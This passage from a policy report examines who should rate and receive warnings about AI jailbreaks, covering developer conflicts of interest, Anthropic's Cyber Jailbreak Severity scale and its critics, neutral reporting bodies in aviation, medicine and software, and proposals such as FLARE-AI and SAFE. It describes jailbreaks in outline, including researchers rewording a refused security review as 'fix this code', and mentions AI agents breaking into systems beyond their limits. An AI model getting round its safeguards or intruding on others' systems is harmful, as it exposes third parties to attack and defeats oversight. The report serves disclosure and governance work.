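A developer also loses if somebody uses the jailbreak in an attack, but most of the harm would fall on other people. The attack may never happen, or nobody may trace it to the model, whereas a high rating creates problems for the developer the same week. The conflict of interest is worst for faults that are expensive to fix and much weaker for those a company can repair in an afternoon, because it has little reason to argue about them.

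Developers have the most control over ratings in their paid bounty programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions against rubrics that researchers cannot see, and that a finding rated top severity by one developer might get a low rating from another. A low grade also gives the fix lower priority, and a researcher who has signed an NDA can't publish the finding to speed it up.

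A developer does not always have the final say. The US government overruled Anthropic in June, the European Commission can demand documents and test models, and a researcher without an NDA can go public. But these remedies are rare and imprecise, and an export control order, for example, cannot change a rating from low to medium. Critics of OpenAI's biology bounty complained that participants have no recourse when the company rejects a submission, and the same usually seems to be true of ordinary reports.

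The argument holds even if everyone is honest. Engineers who have spent months building a classifier will be inclined to see each bypass as an exception, and their managers will readily agree.

### Evidence for and against

Secret rubrics and unanswered emails could mean that developers are playing down warnings, or that their teams are overworked. There is also a safety reason for secrecy, since a detailed biology rubric could tell a terrorist which information matters most. Developers could still make their rubrics more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for enough detail that an expert in the field could tell whether a submission qualifies.

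They also cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates uneven methods and little external input. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. In mid-November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still reported that much of the testing took place inside the companies. This is good evidence that outsiders play little part in these judgments, but it doesn't show that the judgments are wrong.

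Some developers' behaviour counts against the argument. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that two of the three victims had not noticed, and OpenAI told Services Australia about a breach that the agency might never have found. Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. It also kept Mythos from the general public, which must have cost it sales. Anthropic's technical document for Fable 5 reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

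Developers don't hide every warning, but these cases are better evidence of what they publish after they have had time to respond than of how they rate warnings. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure alerted the whole industry, and Google said nothing publicly for seven weeks about break-ins it considered harmless. Developers also choose what to emphasize. Anthropic's statement on the shutdown stressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That is compatible with AISI's quick success, but anyone who read only the statement would have thought the safeguards were harder to beat than they were.

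The Amazon case shows that a developer with a conflict of interest can still judge a warning correctly. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, and the evidence since then mostly supports that. But officials did not believe Anthropic at the time, and the company lost its best model for more than two weeks. A developer's own verdict carries little weight in an emergency, so developers have a selfish reason to want an outside judge.

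Independent experts could better test whether developers underrate warnings by grading a sample of old submissions without seeing the company's grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeals process that would produce similar evidence. An independent expert would assess a disputed submission against a published rubric. The company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include the overrides. The developer would still have the final say, but the statistics would make a habit of marking submissions down visible.

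### Liability as a reason for silence

Lawsuits give a developer a reason not to grade a warning at all. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. This is much easier with a document proving that the company knew of the danger, such as a jailbreak report that staff marked "high" and left open for two months. Legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave made this point in 2024.

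Developers do think about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash. Its initial support shows that it wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that lawyers decide which emails its safety team answers.

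Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy. A researcher who emails a report has a dated copy, and a court can consider what the company should have known as well as what it knew. A record that staff reproduced a jailbreak within a day and fixed it within a week would help the company's defence.

Fear of lawsuits probably has a bigger effect on what companies write down. A company's lawyers would rather see a warning graded "informational" than "critical", and a grade chosen with a trial in mind doesn't help other developers decide how worried to be. Legislators could reduce this pressure by stating in law that a severity grade is not an admission of fault, as the EU's Code of Practice already does for incident reports. Plaintiffs could still use the original report and the date of the fix, which matter more to their case than the grade.

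### Rivals, hosts, evaluators and governments as judges

Moving the judging elsewhere would change the conflict of interest without necessarily removing it.

| Judge | Reason to rate a jailbreak too low | Reason to rate it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cost of the fix, reputation, lawsuits | Few, though it may want to look cautious |
| Rival developer | Its own models may have the same flaw | Damages a competitor |
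| Cloud host | Loses sales if the model goes offline | May sell a competing model |
| Paid evaluator | Needs fees or access from the developer | Reputation depends on finding flaws |
| Government | Wants its national industry to succeed | Gets the blame after an attack; may be in dispute with the developer |

A judge can also be wrong without a bad motive. In Katie Moussouris's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to review code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and manually turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. The refusal made the second answer look like a bypass, although fixing bugs is ordinary work for a coding model. If Moussouris is right, neither Amazon, a host with skilled researchers, nor the officials it spoke to recognised this.

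CNAS wants the government to judge warnings properly. CAISI and the NSA would take in reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate them. The government would then choose a response to match, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. Neither agency sells models, and testing across companies would show whether a flaw was peculiar to one of them. The main weakness is political, because in June the administration was already in a legal fight with the developer it was judging. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it may not want every hacking technique to become widely known.

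*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper published in November 2026, goes further by proposing that US agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and station independent examiners inside the companies. These examiners could check a developer's rating against its own records, which no outsider can do today. The hazard levels would help less with a new jailbreak, because they grade whole models and would take months to write, while a jailbreak may need to be judged the same day.

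Every judge on this list has interests of its own, but those interests differ, so comparing their judgments can be useful. If Anthropic and a competitor both call a jailbreak minor, they are probably right. If they disagree, a third party should run the test. In either case, they need a common way to state their assessments.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of such a scale when Fable 5 came back, having worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking. It runs from CJS-0, "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, critical, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes that Anthropic defines:

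- Capability gain is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the good parts.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on a single vulnerability, it scores 0.
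- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however famous or easy it is. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it because one output is alarming by itself, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

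One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. If the technique worked on nothing else and its finder kept it secret, breadth and discoverability would both be 0, so the total might look modest. But the assessor could still raise the score, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

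Suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw. The model has done the same thing as in the first case, but attackers can now find Log4Shell with any scanner, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

A score therefore needs a date, which makes the developer's control over timing more important. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A developer that takes five months to grade a report may, in good faith, give it a lower score than it deserved when it arrived. The rule that scores can't go down doesn't prevent this, because it applies within one assessment and not to a first assessment made late. Making the comparison as of the report's date would remove any advantage from waiting.

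The floor also doesn't change the scores that go into the sum. Capability gain matters most because a 0 there makes the jailbreak CJS-0, and that score depends on which tools the assessor treats as already available. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak would probably have been rated CJS-0. White House officials cared more about the power of the model behind the safeguards, which the scale doesn't measure directly. Accepting the scale therefore means accepting most of Anthropic's side of the argument in June. Worse, if all the leading models can be jailbroken with similar techniques, each developer could point to the others as proof that a jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new.

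### Criticism and adoption since July

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but many organisations used the scores alone to decide what to fix first, without checking whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach it. CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS. A jailbreak scale could go wrong the same way. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers, and Anthropic's four axes do not distinguish the two cases. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft similarly says that companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

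A developer can hardly know what every deployer has connected to its model, so deployers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most didn't adjust CVSS scores. CNAS's proposed depth axis would help a little, since it separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that last through long agent tasks.

The other criticism is that companies will have trouble being believed if they maintain the scale on which others rate their products. Resilient Cyber would move the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security standards and is developing its own AI scoring system. The writer, a founding member of that project, admits to bias. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS also have people in the project, as do NIST and the NSA, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not end it.

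Rival scales can disagree about what makes a jailbreak serious. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the score that this bounty programme uses:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of developers affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

If 0DIN tests one model from each of six developers, a jailbreak that works on only one model gets 10 × 0.4 × 1/6, or about 0.7 points, from the two shares. One that works on all six gets 4. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak may score lower if other models can produce the same output. Both approaches make sense, because Anthropic's helps decide whether one company must act immediately and 0DIN's helps decide how many companies to notify.

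In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework for grading jailbreaks used for hacking. Kumari lists its factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which are close to Anthropic's four. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the framework to CVSS.

About four months after Anthropic drafted its scale, the industry association, the Forum, released one much like it. The Forum presents its version as an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum's adoption of the scale doesn't answer the objection about ownership. Because the scale covers hacking, it also could not have settled how serious Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapons jailbreak of xAI's model was.

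The Forum has an advantage over a single developer because its members compete with each other. It could ask a second member to score each serious finding independently and, if the two scores differ by more than one level, publish both once the problem is fixed.

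## Neutral recipients of safety reports in aviation, medicine and software

Aviation, medicine and software had to decide who should receive and judge warnings long before AI did. In the United States, each has set up at least one body that receives safety reports and neither sells the product nor punishes the person who reports. The aviation body, set up after a warning reached the wrong people, is the oldest and best documented of those still running.

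### Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. It was still 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. He noticed that one part of his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower. The aircraft hit a mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The board investigates American air accidents but does not regulate airlines.

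About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The crew reported the incident through an anonymous programme that the airline had started that January, promising not to punish pilots or tell outsiders who they were. The airline then contacted the Dulles tower and asked several of its other pilots to read the chart, which they all did correctly. It decided that it had nothing to recommend to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. It sent its own crews a notice explaining that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude, but the notice did not go to TWA's crews.

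NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes the disaster to the lack of any system for passing such information between airlines. That is only part of the explanation, because the FAA had known about the problem for years. In July 1970, TWA itself had written to the FAA that pilots and controllers disagreed about what a clearance without an altitude meant, and called this potentially disastrous. The FAA said it would study the matter. That December it issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstandings, but cancelled it six months later. The US Air Force had also raised the problem. FAA witnesses said at the NTSB's hearing that they had not known of any possible confusion. The NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support them, and listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing causes.

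Other witnesses said that pilots and controllers kept hazards from both the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. Flight 514 therefore showed that people were afraid to report dangers, and that the body that could fix them did not always act on the reports it received. The system that followed was designed mainly to address the fear of reporting.

### How NASA handles a report

The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up an incident reporting system, and the FAA launched one in the spring of 1975. The FAA soon concluded that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could suspend their licences, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of private pilots. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15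 April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake. The procedure in NASA's programme briefing runs as follows:

1. The report arrives online, by post or through an airline that forwards it, and NASA records the date.
2. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
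3. If the report describes a hazard that someone needs to deal with, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It sends back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
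6. The anonymous version of a report chosen for study enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Returning the strip protects reporters because it gives them proof of having filed and leaves NASA without a name to reveal. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that confidentiality has never been broken under NASA's management. But after returning the strip, NASA can't ask the reporter anything else or tell them what happened.

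The FAA gives pilots who report to NASA limited protection, which pilots often call immunity. It promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to enforce its rules, except for reports about crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then waive the fine or suspension only if the pilot can show that they reported the violation to NASA within 10 days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, been the pilot's first in five years, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.

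### What ASRS has achieved

By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small problems. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one.

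No law requires the recipient of an alert to do anything, and according to NASA's briefing, ASRS has no authority to correct hazards itself. The best figures on what recipients do are very old. Billings, a NASA researcher, reported that ASRS sent out 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter and received 108 replies. Recipients were taking action on 70 of the alerts. That is a respectable result for a new system with no power to compel anyone, but nearly half of the alerts had produced no action by then.

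Larger effects are harder to measure. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 rule banning unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight, and with the beginnings of collision-warning equipment for pilots. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the reports prevented. Researchers also cannot use the reports to work out how common a hazard is. The FAA warns that many incidents go unreported, that pilots' estimates often differ from flight recorder data, and that some people file mainly to reduce the blame for breaking a rule.

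NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, puts the cost of processing ASRS reports at about $3 million a year, or around $24 for each of the roughly 126,000 reports NASA expected that year. NASA expected airlines to forward about 85% of these from their own reporting schemes, which suggests that a neutral recipient does not have to replace a company's internal channel. A sister system for railways costs about as much but receives only about 4,000 reports a year, so each costs around $750. A new recipient in a small industry would probably have a cost per report closer to the railway figure, because it has to hire experts before it receives many reports.

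Funding for ASRS has not always kept up with the number of reports. When Linda Connell ran the system, InvestigateWest reported that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that about 10 part-time experts read every report but fully processed only 20%. In May 2025, a routine notice about renewing NASA's permission to collect reports led to fears that the government was about to close the system. Cowing (2025) described and then corrected these fears in *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed?* NASA received 640 public comments, overwhelmingly in support.

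### Data that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines plane and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had safety data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport, but did not analyse it sufficiently or act on it in time. The FAA had also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers.

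The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports more than 15,200 air separation events since 2021. It also reports that board members heard that FAA staff feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. The FAA had handed the Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA almost 50 years earlier to remove that fear.

The NTSB was criticising the FAA's handling of its safety data as a whole, not ASRS specifically. But its findings show that a neutral recipient can't fix a hazard by itself. A controller who sends NASA an honest report still relies on the FAA to read the resulting alert and change the route. The FAA did not act before the 2025 collision, much as it had not acted after TWA's letter of 1970, and no reporting system will prevent a third case unless someone can require the FAA to respond.

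### Patient Safety Organizations

American medicine began a similar effort after the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated in 1999 that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Doctors feared malpractice suits much as pilots feared losing their licences. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs).

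A patient safety organization (PSO) is usually a private body that a hospital pays to study its mistakes. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the federal health department, keeps the official list of PSOs but does not run them. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug because two vials look alike. She reports this inside the hospital, which sends the report to its PSO. The PSO compares it with reports from its other clients, tells the hospital what it finds, and can warn those clients without naming anyone. It may also contribute anonymous data to a national network of databases.

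The law generally prevents a patient's lawyer from obtaining the report or using it in court, and anyone who discloses it improperly risks a fine. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, so the patient can still sue over the dose. Courts have disagreed about where the protection ends. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use this law to withhold incident records that state law required them to keep and that the state constitution let patients see.

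Patient safety organizations (PSOs) are less neutral than NASA because their clients pay them, and a hospital company can set up its own. They also cannot make a hospital do anything. If a PSO learns from several hospitals that a device is dangerous, it is legally allowed, but not required, to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

A 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO). Of these, 97% found it valuable and 80% said its feedback had helped to prevent future events, though these are the opinions of customers who chose to buy the service. Separate reviews by the same office found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm from their care in October 2008, just before the first PSOs opened, and 25% in October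 2018. Many other things changed in those ten years, so this is not a test of PSOs, but any effect they had was too small to stand out.

One likely reason is that few mistakes enter the system. In 2012, the inspector general estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff often did not recognise an event as something to report. Confidentiality can't help with events that nobody notices, in hospitals or in ASRS.

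### Device makers that report on themselves

By contrast, the FDA's system for medical devices makes reporting compulsory, and most reports come from manufacturers. The FDA introduced it in 1984, and Congress extended it to hospitals in 1990 after federal auditors found that hospitals were reporting less than 1% of device problems to the agency.

A medical device manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has failed in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the public needs urgent protection. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days, but it normally reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore investigates its own product, decides whether it must report the event, and writes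 the account that the FDA reads. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, as with incident reports under the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

Unlike NASA and the PSOs, the FDA can demand more information, warn doctors and, in serious cases, order a recall. Most reports go into MAUDE, a public database that doctors and lawyers can search. But the system depends on the manufacturer's decision to file.

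The case of Philips shows the danger of relying on a company to assess complaints about its own product. In 2021 it recalled millions of breathing machines, used by people with sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023 that the company had held back more than 3,700 complaints about the foam over 11 years. Philips said that it had judged the earlier complaints case by case. The rules require manufacturers to do this, but a company that does so can overlook a pattern it has an incentive not to see.

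The FDA itself kept other reports out of public view. From the late 1990s, its alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-understood problems instead of individual reports. The aim was to save staff from reading thousands of near-identical accounts, which was reasonable for an agency that now receives over two million device reports a year. But the summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE showed 84 injuries and malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions were in files that surgeons and the public could not see.

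The FDA ended the programme within months and released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents over 20 years. It also reviewed surgical staplers and counted 366 deaths in reports between 2011 and March 2018. In 2021 it put staplers for internal use under stricter rules. The FDA already had the reports, so journalists contributed as much to the reform as the reporting system did. A recipient that is independent of the manufacturer can still leave the public badly misinformed if no one else can see the reports.

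### The CERT Coordination Center

The best-known neutral recipient in software is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which neither sells software nor regulates it. In November 1988, a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators had no agreed place to send information or get advice, and within weeks the Defense Department's research agency responded by funding CERT/CC. The center was still receiving Defense Department funding in 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*).

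A researcher usually goes to the software's maker first and turns to CERT/CC if the maker doesn't answer or many companies need to know. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff check the report as well as they can and decide whether to take it on. They may refuse a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept a report, they contact the makers, pass on the details and start planning to publish.

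Under a policy that took effect in October 2000, CERT/CC publishes a software flaw 45 days after the report, whether or not the maker has fixed it (CERT/CC, 2000). Its current guidance counts the days from its first attempt to contact the maker, so a company can't delay publication by ignoring the email. CERT/CC may publish sooner if criminals are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

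CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends its 45-day deadline for publishing flaws against people who would rather keep a flaw quiet until there is a fix. Researchers who can't find a responsible way to disclose a flaw often feel they have to publish it themselves to force the maker to act, sometimes with working attack code. The policy also argues that a shorter deadline would not help much, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. If a maker disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC publishes the maker's statement beside its own.

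CERT/CC promises reporters less protection than NASA does. It gives the software's maker the reporter's name unless the reporter asks it not to, and it credits the reporter publicly unless they decline. Researchers mostly want the credit. CERT/CC can't stop a company from suing a reporter, though a company will look worse if it sues over a report that CERT/CC has verified.

There is fairly good evidence that the threat of publication speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure raised the chance that a software maker would release a repair at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Makers also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed, even though it has no legal power over them. Some of that difference may arise because CERT/CC takes on more important flaws,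 which makers would fix quickly anyway.

### Flaws that affect many companies

A neutral coordinator is most useful when one flaw affects many products. In 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, which would have let attackers send people to fake sites. Nearly every company that made software for this system had vulnerable products. If one company had published a repair on its own, attackers could have studied it and used the flaw against the other companies' customers. The companies worked in secret with help from CERT/CC and released their repairs on the same day, 8 July. Others worked out the details and leaked them about two weeks later, when the repairs were available but many organisations had not yet installed them.

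CERT/CC's policy lets it give early details of a vulnerability to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including makers whose products may turn out to be unaffected, operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk, and its own sponsors. Sharing with sponsors is a concern because CERT/CC is funded by the US government, whose intelligence agencies break into foreign computers. A Chinese or Russian software company might therefore reasonably hesitate to confide in CERT/CC.

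The companies affected by Spectre and Meltdown did not use a neutral coordinator. These were flaws in how processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need. They could let a program read other programs' secrets, including those of other customers on a shared cloud computer. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported them to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies told some large partners, including Microsoft and Amazon, and planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system, journalists published on 2 January, and the companies had to go public the next day.

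Many people who needed to prepare had heard nothing. Smaller cloud companies had to rush to protect their customers, while their largest competitors had been working on it for months. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the government's cybersecurity team beforehand because it had no sign that anyone had used the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had given early notice to companies including Lenovo and Alibaba, both Chinese. Intel did not give early notice to CERT/CC, whose first public notice advised people to replace their processors. CERT/CC soon changed this advice to installing updates, and it probably would not have made the mistake with a few weeks' warning.

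The companies had a reasonable case for telling few people. The flaws were unusually difficult to repair, every additional person could leak the secret, and CERT/CC's own policy would have allowed far more than 45 days for a hardware flaw. The secret held for seven months, a long time given how many engineers knew it. But Intel was choosing which of its own customers to warn, and large customers had an advantage. CERT/CC would also have had to keep the list short, but it had no sales to protect.

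### The catalogue that nearly lost its funding

Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people coordinating over a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the programme with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. Security tools, repair notices and government advisories all use the numbers, and the catalogue grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024.

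Many software makers can issue numbers for flaws in their own products, so a company could refuse to number a flaw that embarrasses it. CERT/CC prefers to let makers assign the numbers, but its policy says it will assign one if the maker declines. This modest check on the maker's judgment works because someone outside the company can create the record.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its federal contract would run out the next day, which could have stopped new entries to the catalogue used by security teams around the world. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that managed the contract, extended it for 11 months that night. Some board members announced a separate foundation to take over the programme, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. The catalogue never stopped, but thousands of companies had been relying on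 a free service that depended on one federal contract. Having several catalogues would protect against that, but their different numbering would bring back the confusion that CVE was set up to end.

### What each system depends on

The table compares the four systems that receive reports. It omits CVE because CVE mainly names flaws already reported elsewhere.

| | ASRS | Patient Safety Organizations | FDA device reporting | CERT/CC |
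|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1976 | 2005 act | 1984 | 1988 |
| Who runs it | NASA, for the FAA | Mostly private bodies on a federal list | The regulator | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Main reporters | Aviation staff | Hospitals | Manufacturers | Security researchers |
| Promise to the reporter | No name kept; penalty waived for some honest mistakes | Courts generally can't obtain the report | A report is not an admission | Credit, or anonymity on request |
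| Who must act on a report | Nobody | Nobody | The manufacturer, and the FDA can force it to | Nobody, but publication follows in about 45 days |
| What the public sees | Selected anonymous reports | Very little | Most reports, but not the old summaries | Published flaws, with the maker's reply |
| Worst weakness | Relies on the FAA to respond | Relies on hospital staff to notice and report | Relies on the manufacturer to be candid | Can decline reports; may be left out |

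ASRS depends above all on its reporters' trust. A single leaked name could undo decades of work, and the FAA could do as much damage by fining a pilot who had met all its conditions. ASRS also depends on pilots' personal stake in safety, since they could die in the crashes their reports help prevent. Airlines, too, mostly gain when their competitors fly safely, because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. Hospitals and software companies have weaker reasons to share what they know, and so would AI developers, whose models can harm people who have never used them.

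CERT/CC depends less on software makers' trust because it sets a deadline for publishing flaws. A software maker has reason to respond even if it distrusts CERT/CC, since the flaw will become public either way. The threat of publication is much weaker for problems such as a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons, because publishing it would mainly help attackers.

The FDA has more power than the others to act on a dangerous product and to make companies report. But its system depends on manufacturers reporting their own failures and on the agency reading what they send. A neutral recipient could make the reports more candid, though someone would still have to read two million of them a year.

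American aviation combines both designs. It has a confidential channel that waives penalties, and compulsory accident investigation by the NTSB, which has no stake in the airline or the regulator. But the FAA still doesn't have to answer an ASRS alert by a fixed date or publish its reason if it does nothing. Requiring this would add little work, since NASA sends only a few dozen alerts a month, and controllers at Reagan National could have cited the rule when nothing changed.

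## Proposals for a neutral recipient of AI warnings

CERT/CC has begun to take reports about AI, but no organisation yet handles reports about frontier models the way CERT/CC does for software or NASA does for aviation. Five schemes offer parts of such a service, though some of them have only been proposed.

### FLARE-AI

A researcher who finds a flaw affecting a dozen companies' models may need a day or more to fill in all the companies' forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). They released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 to replace those forms with a single form. Anyone can use it to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system.

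The form first asks whether the flaw has already done harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Six fields are required and about two dozen are optional. The reporter then downloads the report and chooses who should get it from a list that includes developers, CERT/CC, CISA and public databases of AI incidents.

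FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, and the reporter can stay anonymous. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that only three of 12 existing reporting systems allowed anonymous reports. But nobody at FLARE-AI checks or rates a report, or follows up with a company that ignores one. Each recipient judges reports for itself, and none has to reply. The tool also can't protect a researcher from a lawsuit or an account ban.

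Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as sending submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. But at launch its builders, who include CERT staff, called it a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. In 2025, Longpre and Appel had called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would also decide how long a flaw should stay secret and consider requests for more time. FLARE-AI routes reports but does not provide staff to make those decisions.

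### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) mainly covers agents that exceed their limits. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed it. Nvidia launched the alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now runs it. Hugging Face helped write the SAFE draft, which appeared on 4 August.

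Under the draft, developers, deployers, cloud companies, independent researchers and infrastructure operators could all join, and governments could observe but not control it. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong. They would also have to report some near misses. Believing that the target was a simulation would not be an excuse, so the explanation for the break-ins from Irregular's test environment would not have been accepted.

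The draft sets these deadlines:

- a warning to affected organisations as soon as possible, and within 72 hours to customers whose data a member credibly believes was exposed;
- a confidential first report to SAFE within four business days;
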